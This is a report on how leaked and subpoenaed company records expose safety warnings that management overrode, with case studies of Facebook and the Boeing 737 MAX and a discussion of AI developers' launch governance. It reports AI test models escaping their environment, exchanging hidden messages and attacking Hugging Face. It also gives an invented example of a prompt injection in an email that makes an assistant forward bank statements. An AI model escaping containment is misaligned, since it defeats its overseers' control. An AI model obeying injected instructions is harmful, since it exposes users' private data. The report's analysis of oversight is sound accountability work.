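# Leaked and Court-Ordered Company Documents as Precedents for Exposing Overridden Safety Warnings at AI Developers

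## What counts as an overridden warning, and how outsiders learn of one

Companies sometimes release a product after their own employees have warned that it may hurt people. The warning, the replies to it and the decision to go ahead are in the company's email, chat logs, test reports and board minutes, but the public sees only the product and the announcement. If harm follows, the company can say that nobody foresaw it, and outsiders cannot check until some of those records become public. Many such records have emerged from social media, aircraft and tobacco companies. The same problem now arises with AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train and release advanced AI models.

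In this report, an internal warning is a statement by someone inside a company that a product or decision may cause a particular harm. An override is a decision to go ahead despite an unresolved internal warning, made by someone who knew of the warning and had the power to stop. Reconstruction means using records and testimony to work out who warned whom, when, and what the company decided.

### Five tests for an override

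The definition of an override breaks down into five tests, and an episode has to pass all of them.

1. The warning named a particular harm. "This model will help strangers find a user's home address" passes. "We are moving too fast" does not, because no later event could show that it was right or wrong.
2. The warning came before the decision. An email from the day after a launch proves that someone was worried, and nothing about what the company ignored.
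3. The warning reached someone able to stop or change the product.
4. The decision went ahead with the concern unresolved. Nobody had fixed the fault or given a reason to think the harm would not occur.
5. The record shows what the decider knew.

Unlike the others, the last test is about proof rather than events. An executive can override a warning in a phone call that leaves no record, and nobody outside could then prove it. The tests also exclude some bad conduct. An executive who makes it clear that bad news is unwelcome may never receive the warning, and many people would blame that executive more than one who read it and misjudged the danger. Such conduct may be negligent or worse, but it is a different accusation from saying that a particular person knew and went ahead, and it needs different evidence.

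### Events that resemble an override

A warning may never reach a company's leaders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". These facts do not establish that anyone overrode a warning, though they may amount to a serious failure of oversight. As far as outsiders know, the team that noticed the messages in May did not name any harm, and the staff in June advised carrying on. The public does not know whether OpenAI's directors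 heard about the earlier escapes.

Sometimes the company answers an objection on its merits. Suppose a tester reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice, and a colleague reruns the test and finds that the tester had loaded an old version. The concern counts as resolved even if the tester remains unhappy or the colleague later turns out to be wrong, provided that the answer addressed the harm and not just the launch date.

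A risk that a company knowingly accepts under a stated rule is harder to distinguish from an override. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if tests show that a model has reached a capability level at which misuse could do severe harm, the company may still release it once protections have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". The considerations include how well the protections work, how wide the release is and what comparable public models already allow. This comes close to saying that a risk is acceptable when the company finds it acceptable, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Because a rule that loose could cover almost any decision, the distinction depends on whether the rule existed before the decision and whether anyone checked its conditions.

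OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model shows that it can be arguable whether a company accepted a risk under its own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability under the company's policy, that OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen protections, and that those protections were now sufficient. On that account, OpenAI appears to have followed its rules. But the policy had told OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified what adequate protections would be, and Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without updating the policy to specify them. This objection bears on whether OpenAI followed its policy, but it doesn't identify an internal warning that OpenAI could have overridden.

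A skipped procedure can matter a good deal, but it is evidence of an overridden warning only if somebody had warned what would follow from skipping it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, lists lapses that it found in October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

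Lastly, a company may hide research from the public. It might study a harm, confirm it and withhold the report without any employee objecting. That deceives customers and perhaps regulators. The same documents may prove both concealment and an overridden warning, but a concealed study does not by itself show that anyone asked the company to stop.

### An invented launch

Suppose an AI developer plans to release an assistant that reads and sends a user's email. The launch is set for 12 March, and the head of product can postpone it. Five messages survive.

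- On 3 March a tester writes to the safety lead that an incoming email containing hidden instructions can take over the assistant. In 14 of 200 trials it forwarded the user's bank statements to a stranger.
- On 5 March the safety lead sends these results to the head of product and asks for a two-week delay.
- On 6 March the head of product replies that the problem is clear, and that the date will stand if engineers can build a filter by the 10th.
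- On 10 March an engineer reports to the head of product that the filter barely works: the assistant still forwarded the statements in 11 of 200 trials.
- On 11 March the head of product thanks the engineer for "the filter numbers" and tells everyone that the launch is on for the next day.

With all five messages in hand, this is an override. Now take away the engineer's report of 10 March.

| Test | All five messages | Without the message of 10 March |
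|---|---|---|
| Named a particular harm | Passes: theft of bank statements | Passes |
| Came before the decision | Passes: eight days earlier | Passes |
| Reached someone able to stop the launch | Passes: the head of product replied | Passes |
| Went ahead unresolved | Passes: the filter had failed | Not shown: the filter may have worked |
| Record of what the decider knew | Passes: knew the fault remained | In part: knew of the fault, perhaps believed it fixed |

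The four remaining messages fit two stories equally well. In one, the head of product read that the filter had failed and launched anyway. In the other, "the filter numbers" were excellent, and the company had answered the objection on its merits. A careful investigator would grade the incomplete record "not shown" rather than "did not happen" and look for the numbers. The gap does not prove that anyone destroyed evidence. An employee who copied the other messages may not have had access to the engineer's, a request for documents may have covered the wrong dates or people, or the company may have withheld the report as privileged legal advice.

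### Who decides on an AI launch

Whether a warning reached someone able to stop a launch depends on who holds that power. At a large AI developer, safety teams test the model, an internal review board often examines their results, executives decide whether to launch it, and directors oversee the executives.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a new model before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs special protections, they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. These reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The panel has no veto, and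 leadership appoints its members and can decide without its participation. The board's safety committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. A warning that reached only the advisory group would therefore fail the test of reaching someone able to stop the launch.

OpenAI says it will document the reports that the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the company also commits to a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If OpenAI keeps these commitments, its records should show an override at this level fairly clearly, as a recommendation against release followed by an executive's decision to release.

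That holds only for extreme dangers. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The stolen bank statements in the invented example would fall far below that threshold, so nobody would have to write a report about them for the advisory group, and the evidence would be mostly in ordinary messages. The rules also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was under revision. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Anyone reconstructing a launch from that summer would first have to establish which rules and teams existed on the launch date.

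Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should proceed. Afterwards, they must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These records would help someone reconstruct an overridden warning, because they include both the criticism and the decision. The board and the trust have to approve a decision beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model,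 so a given launch may have no full report. Staff can separately report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic commits to documenting each report and its findings.

Google's Launch Review forum approves new models (Google, 2026), and a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, complements it. Google's published rules give less detail about who is responsible for what, and a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises their reliance on internal judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten earned at least half marks for defining how they make launch decisions, but it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. These policies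 are only promises about how a company will behave, and several developers have since rewritten theirs.

Directors leave minutes, requests for information and formal resolutions, but outsiders rarely see them. In 2026, however, during Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, the chair of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and, as Not For Private Gain notes, met no pushback. OpenAI heeded these warnings, or at least acted on the committee's concerns. It remains unknown when the committee made the requests or what worried it.

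Public safety documents do not fill the gap. OpenAI published test results in *Path to Astra*, including that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The post does not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether any employee objected. Outsiders know even less about models that a developer uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that Californian and European rules require some reporting on internal use but do not specify which details developers should disclose or make public. The Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing, so the important decision may be whether to train or test a model, well before any launch.

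### How the records get out

A document trove is a large body of internal company records that has become available to outsiders. Three troves serve as the main precedents.

The Facebook Papers are internal research and discussions that Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied before leaving Facebook in 2021. She gave them to US securities regulators, Congress and the press.

The Boeing records concern the 737 MAX airliner. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators obtained emails and messages about the aircraft's design and approval, and shareholders later obtained records of the board's discussions.

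The tobacco archives hold millions of documents that cigarette makers had to hand over in lawsuits, most of them in the 1990s. Settlements then made the documents public.

Behind these troves lie four routes, which differ in who can start them and who can refuse.

Whistleblower disclosure is an insider's release of information about wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, legislature, journalist or the public. Any employee with access to the information can disclose it without the company's permission. The company can only deter disclosure, by restricting access beforehand or threatening dismissal and lawsuits.

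A records request is an official letter asking for documents, typically from a legislator or a regulator. The company can decline, or send only some of them, with no immediate legal penalty. The only pressure to comply comes from publicity and the chance that a stronger measure will follow.

Outsiders usually compel disclosure with a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to produce documents or testify. Legislative committees, prosecutors and some agencies can issue one, as can the parties to a lawsuit through the court. The recipient may contest it, but risks punishment for contempt by refusing without valid grounds. Enforcement can be slow, particularly for a congressional committee, which must win a vote in its chamber and then rely on prosecutors or judges.

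Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Only someone with a legal claim can start it, and a judge may dismiss the case before discovery begins. A company can object that a demand is irrelevant, too burdensome or covered by legal privilege, and the judge decides. The documents go to the opposing lawyers, and the public may have to wait for a trial or a settlement to see any of them.

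## Insider disclosure: the Facebook Papers

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on false claims about elections and public affairs. In December 2020, Facebook broke up her department, Civic Integrity, and she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. By the time she left in May 2021, she had photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal material. Facebook, which also owns Instagram, renamed its parent company Meta that October.

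### From a phone camera to an archive

Facebook's staff posted research, proposals and arguments on Workplace, an internal social network that most employees could search. Haugen photographed posts and slides on her laptop screen with her phone, which was less likely to alert security staff than downloading files. She could read material from far outside her own team, including slides prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, but not executives' email.

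The Journal began its series, the Facebook Files, on 13 September 2021 without naming Haugen. Lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, took her evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies. As Cullen recounts in *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*, Haugen revealed her identity on the CBS programme 60 Minutes on 3 October, testified to a Senate committee on 5 October, and filed eight complaints with the SEC. Her lawyers also gave Congress copies of the documents with many employees' names blacked out. A consortium of news organisations obtained these copies, called them the Facebook Papers, and began publishing stories from them on 22 October. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab later built a searchable archive, FBarchive, so that researchers could read the documents themselves, not just journalists' extracts.

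Haugen's legal protection varied a good deal from step to step.

| Step | When | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing internal posts | Until May 2021 | Uncertain. Courts tend to ask whether an employee took only what a report to the authorities reasonably needed |
| Giving documents to the Journal | Before September 2021 | Very little for her. The US constitution protects the newspaper |
| Complaints to the SEC | First eight by 3 October 2021 | Strong. Federal law forbids retaliation, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop such reports |
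| Testimony and redacted copies for Congress | October 2021 | Fairly strong. A 2002 law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud to Congress |
| News consortium | From 22 October 2021 | As with the Journal |
| Harvard archive | Later | No whistleblower law covers it. Redaction protects the employees named in the pages |

Going to the press was the riskiest step. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected reports to officials and supervisors but not to journalists. Haugen had already resigned, so her main remaining risk was a lawsuit for breaking her confidentiality agreement. On 30 September, Facebook's head of safety told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to them. Facebook did not sue her.

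### Why the complaints were about investors

No US agency was responsible for deciding whether a social network was safe for teenagers, and no federal law protected an employee simply for reporting that it was not. The SEC, however, could act if a listed company had misled its shareholders. Haugen's lawyers relied on this authority, arguing that a publicly traded company must "not lie to its investors", as Denzer reports in *Facebook (FB) whistleblower Frances Haugen has filed multiple complaints with the SEC*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that each of the eight complaints accused Facebook of misstatements or omissions that could affect its valuation. Whistleblower Aid filed two more in February 2022, making similar accusations about climate and COVID-19 misinformation, according to The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19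 misinformation*.

To show that Facebook misled investors, a complaint needs only a public statement and an internal finding that contradicts it. The complaints are therefore better evidence that Facebook concealed findings than that it overrode warnings. Anyone looking for an overridden warning has to check the underlying documents.

### The ranking change of 2018

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly between friends and family. According to the internal scoring scheme the Journal published, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Ignoring adjustments for how close the users were, a post with 100 likes would score 100, while one with ten likes and ten long angry comments would score 310. The system also favoured posts predicted to be reshared in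 long chains.

Facebook's data scientists warned that this promoted harmful material, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Tests suggested that removing the boost for long reshare chains reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed that boost for civic and health posts.

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg extending the fix to other subjects. Afterwards she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure the company was trying to raise.

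This is the best case for an override in Haugen's documents. The warning described a harm and reached Zuckerberg, who could act on it but declined the wider fix while the problem remained. However, the account of his decision comes from Stepanov. Her note is good evidence because she had been in the room and wrote it at the time, but it does not give Zuckerberg's own reasons or show how large he understood the harm to be. It also concerns his 2020 decision, not the system's launch in 2018. Most of the published warnings came after the launch, so they do not show that he overrode anyone when he introduced the system.

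Later research only partly supports the warning. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, removed reshared posts from some consenting users' feeds for three months around the 2020 election, and reported the results in *Science* in 2023. The users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. These results support the staff's worry about what reshares spread more than the larger claim that the feed was changing people's politics.

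### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook prepared temporary "break glass" measures, such as demoting posts its software flagged as likely to incite violence and slowing the growth of risky groups. On 5 November it removed a group called Stop the Steal, which had gained more than 300,000 members in about a day. On 9 November a data scientist told colleagues that posts alleging election fraud accounted for about 10% of American views of political posts. Facebook relaxed some of the measures after the election and brought several back on 6 January 2021, when a crowd attacked the Capitol.

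Haugen told 60 Minutes that Facebook had put growth ahead of safety by switching the measures off. One of her SEC complaints, which CBS News published, also covers the election and the attack. But the best-known documents only weakly support this accusation. The data scientist had measured how widely the fraud claims were circulating, and had not warned that lifting a particular measure would lead to violence. Many of the angriest staff posts date from 6 January, after the decision to switch the measures off. An internal review from 2021 found that Facebook had dealt with the groups one by one and had been slow to recognise that they formed a movement, which suggests it may have failed to see the danger in time.

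Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, replied that the company had kept many measures in place through the inauguration, relaxed others in response to conditions on and off the platform, and made some permanent, including its decision to stop recommending political groups. Showing an override would require a dated list of the measures, the name of whoever lifted each one, and any objection that person had received. The published documents do not supply all three for any measure.

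### The research on Instagram and teenagers

Instagram's researchers studied teenagers' mental health from 2019 to 2021, using interviews, diaries and surveys. One study in 2019 combined a survey of about 2,500 teenagers in the US and Britain with closer work with 40. A slide from that year read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 presentation was more careful, stating that 32% of the girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

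The Journal reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it. Haugen's documents do not show a clear decision to ignore it. The closest case is Project Daisy, a plan to hide the number of likes on posts. Teenagers had told researchers that like counts made them anxious, but when Instagram tested hiding them, overall well-being did not measurably improve. Staff still recommended a launch, partly because parents and the press would welcome it. In 2021 Facebook's leaders did adopt a weaker version, which made hiding likes optional on Instagram.

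| Test | Ranking fix, April 2020 | Emergency measures | Instagram research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a particular harm | Passes | In part: measured fraud claims, not the danger of lifting a measure | Passes |
| Came before the decision | Passes | In part: some warnings did, many came on 6 January | Not shown: no single decision |
| Reached someone able to stop or change the product | Passes: Zuckerberg | Not shown | Passes: cited to Zuckerberg in 2020 |
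| Went ahead unresolved | Passes, outside civic and health posts | Disputed | In part: concern remained, but no refused fix |
| Record of what the decider knew | In part: a colleague's note | Not shown | In part: a presentation, no recorded reply |

### Facebook's reply

Zuckerberg told investors on 25 October 2021 that journalists were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. The complaint had a serious argument behind it. Employees at a company with tens of thousands of staff write a great many internal posts, and those assigned to look for problems will write many posts about problems. A collection of only those posts would make the company seem to have nothing but problems. Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, and that she told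 senators several times that she had not worked on the subject they were asking about. These points matter in judging whether executives overrode a safety warning, which depends on what happened in those meetings.

Facebook published two of the slide decks from its Instagram research, with its own notes in the margins. It said that some findings came from only 40 teenagers, that the studies recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram rather than its effects, and that the Journal had left out favorable findings. The survey had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. On 11 of them, more of the teenage girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Even on body image, most said that Instagram helped or made no difference. The suicide figures covered only teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts. Facebook said that about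 1% of all those surveyed felt that such thoughts had begun on Instagram.

Facebook defended the ranking change too. It had expected the new system to reduce the time people spent on the site, and that time fell by about 50 million hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to maximise attention above all else. More generally, a company indifferent to harm would not have paid for the research, and publishing such work as a scandal would discourage other companies from doing any.

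Some of these points are right. "One in three teen girls" was a misleading headline for a result about girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and 40 interviews cannot establish how common a problem is. But the objection about sample size does not apply to the survey of 2,500, and an internal warning has to give decision-makers reason to think a particular harm may occur, not prove causation. As for missing context, Facebook held all the other documents and chose to publish two decks. It may have had good reasons, such as employees' privacy, but outsiders could not check its claim that the other documents would look better until someone could compel it to produce more.

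### What the lawsuits added

US states investigated Meta after the Journal's reports, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The investigation led to a federal lawsuit in October 2023, and families and school districts filed thousands more lawsuits. Through investigation and discovery, the plaintiffs obtained emails and chats between executives that Haugen had not been able to access.

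Unlike the Instagram research, one exchange documents a decision to overrule a safety objection. In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president of product design, argued for keeping the ban, and the material for a meeting with Zuckerberg included outside experts' concerns about body dysmorphia, an obsessive distress over imagined flaws in one's looks. According to the states' complaint, the meeting was cancelled, and in April 2020 Zuckerberg rejected the ban, writing that there was "clear demand" for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but wanted it on record that she thought it was wrong given the risks.

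Here the warning named a harm and reached the chief executive before he made the decision, and records of both sides of the exchange survive. The remaining dispute is whether he resolved the concern. Meta can argue that he answered it on its merits, since he asked for evidence and found none, and that it still bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. The states can argue that the lack of a study is no reason to think the harm won't occur, particularly when experts have just warned of it. On balance this looks like an override, and it is better documented than anything on teenagers in the files Haugen disclosed.

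The complaint about small samples does not apply to another internal survey, which covered roughly 238,000 users. About one in eight of those under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, though this survey also relied on users' own reports. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, drew on it when he wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day that Haugen testified.

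Court filings unsealed in 2025 also described Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Unlike the Instagram surveys, the experiment tested cause and effect. Meta ended the work and did not publish it. The company says the method was flawed because people might have reported feeling better simply because they expected to. That objection is reasonable, though the filings also quote staff who thought the result was real.

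### The trials of 2026

In March 2026, in the first of the families' cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with her on every question and two with the companies, and that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) breaks the $6 million in damages down into $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 in punitive damages against YouTube.

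The punitive damages are more telling than the negligence finding, which did not require that anyone knew of the danger. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is liable for them only if someone senior took part in or approved the conduct. The jury did not have to identify that person or the decision involved. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

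The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety. According to PBS, the jurors examined internal correspondence and reports, and considered whether specific statements by Zuckerberg and other executives had misled users. The legal news service MLex reported the state's argument that Meta's assurances contradicted research it had kept secret. Haugen had made much the same accusation in her SEC complaints, but about misleading investors rather than consumers. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million.

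The states' own trial might have tested who knew what, but it ended early. It opened in Oakland in August 2026. Béjar testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record. Before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion and agreed to new limits for children, including a cap on daily use. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) later put the value at up to $18 billion, and reported that by 30 October Meta had also settled with both teenagers in the next Los Angeles trial. The settlements show that Meta preferred not to risk a verdict, but they don't establish what happened with any particular warning.

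A separate New Mexico case came closest to a court finding that Facebook had ignored its staff, though it concerned promises to users and had little to do with teenagers. In September a jury found nearly 44 million violations of consumer law. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) lists five subjects on which the jury found wilful deception: control of personal data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and the company's response after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested users' data. The state won 31 of 34 questions. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including COVID-19 misinformation.

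In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. Meta says it will appeal.

The verdict on equal enforcement supports the first story in the Facebook Files. In it, the Journal described cross-check, a programme that treated celebrities and politicians more leniently, and quoted a 2019 internal review: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Zuckerberg disputed in testimony that the list of favoured users contradicted the company's promises, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*, but the jury found wilful deception on the subject.

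### The limits of one insider's selection

Haugen's photographs proved that particular warnings existed. Facebook disputed what the pages meant but did not seriously dispute that they were genuine, so it could no longer say that nobody inside the company had raised these problems. The states and the families' lawyers also learned from the photographs what to ask for. A demand that names a project, an author and a month is much harder to resist than one for "all documents about safety", which invites years of argument.

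The documents Haugen copied show less about executives' decisions than about employees' warnings. Employees posted research on Workplace for colleagues to read, whereas executives often made decisions by email or in meetings. An employee with Haugen's access would therefore collect many warnings but few responses to them, even if she chose documents impartially. The filter exchange became public only because the states could demand executives' messages. Later employees may find less to copy because Meta restricted access to sensitive research after the leak.

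One person's selection also cannot show how often leaders overrode their staff. If it contains ten rejected safety proposals, the company might have considered 12 in total or 200. Haugen was looking for evidence of harm, so she had little reason to photograph a routine approval of a safety fix. Estimating the rate would require every proposal from a given team over a given period, including the ones that leaders accepted.

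## Records demanded by Congress and shareholders: the Boeing 737 MAX

Haugen could copy only what a Facebook employee could see on a laptop, but a committee of Congress can also ask a company for executives' email and question the people who wrote it. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did both after the two 737 MAX crashes. Its 238-page report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes what Boeing's staff knew and wrote while they developed the plane.

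### One sensor and two crashes

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new plane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers mounted the new engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some manoeuvres at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), this tended to make the nose rise further, risking a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

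The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had built an earlier version for an Air Force tanker that used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. The airliner's version lacked these protections. In March 2016 Boeing made it more powerful, allowing it to act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.

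On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the plane's previous flight, and that crew survived because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them to use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser. Until the Lion Air crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

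### How the committee got the records

The committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash. By 1 April 2019 it had sent records requests to Boeing and to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US. Over 18 months it wrote 23 letters, 12 of them records requests, and held two dozen official interviews. It received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It had already reported that figure, after nine requests, in its preliminary findings of March 2020 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), so most of the documents probably arrived in the first year. In May 2020 staff interviewed the two managers who had run the 737 MAX programme, and could question them about documents the staff had already read.

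Employees also contacted the committee through a web link for whistleblowers, according to its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). A whistleblower supplied a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised representatives, employees who check parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. In the survey, 39% of respondents had perceived "undue pressure". A request for records about MCAS might well not have produced it.

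The committee probably obtained Boeing's records without a subpoena. It had the power to issue one, but its account of its methods lists only letters, hearings and interviews, and Boeing described its cooperation as voluntary. But Boeing was under unusual pressure to cooperate. Federal prosecutors were already using grand jury subpoenas, and the company needed the FAA's permission to return its grounded planes to service. An AI developer might be in a stronger position and could then more easily decline. Requests were also less effective for getting interviews than for getting records. The committee never managed to interview Mark Forkner, formerly the 737's chief technical pilot, or three former senior FAA officials.

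Boeing could also decide when to hand over documents. In November 2016 Forkner told a colleague by instant message that MCAS was "running rampant" in a flight simulator, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing gave this exchange to the Justice Department in February 2019. The committee and the FAA received it only in October, more than six months after the committee's first request and less than two weeks before Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified to the House. News outlets reported it within a day.

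Boeing sent Congress and the FAA a second batch of more than 100 pages in late December 2019, and released a version with names blacked out on 9 January 2020. Most of the press coverage quoted employees' jokes about the plane. The same release contained much better evidence in emails from 2013 about playing down MCAS and about a safety feature that Boeing refused to install.

### The question about one sensor

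On 17 December 2015 a Boeing engineer, who was also an authorised representative, asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the software made some check. The House committee's report quotes no reply.

The subject came up again after a test flight on 13 June 2016, when MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. Two days later an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The pilots on both flights that later crashed fought MCAS. Participants in a meeting on 22 June agreed to slightly change the point at which MCAS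 would trigger, decided that a false sensor reading did not require a redesign, and ordered no further flight tests.

The engineers did get answers, although after the crashes these emails can look like ignored alarms. Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activations, and concluded that crews could cope using well-understood techniques. A mistaken answer on the merits still counts as an answer under the five tests, but this was a poor one. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, and a simple test could have shown that MCAS did not shut down.

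There is also no evidence that the question reached the top of the programme. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee's staff that he had not known then that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. No engineers reported to him directly. He said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

### The slow test pilot

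On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about a simulator exercise in which the stabiliser had moved without a command. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds, the response time FAA guidance assumes. The other had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the plane. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, assuming "that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", or one level lower, as hazardous.

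Boeing settled on a rating of "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The higher rating would have made it hard to justify relying on one sensor, because under FAA guidance quoted by the House committee, no single component's failure should lead to a catastrophic outcome. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew of the result, but Boeing could find no record of sending the documents to the FAA and said the rules had not required it to.

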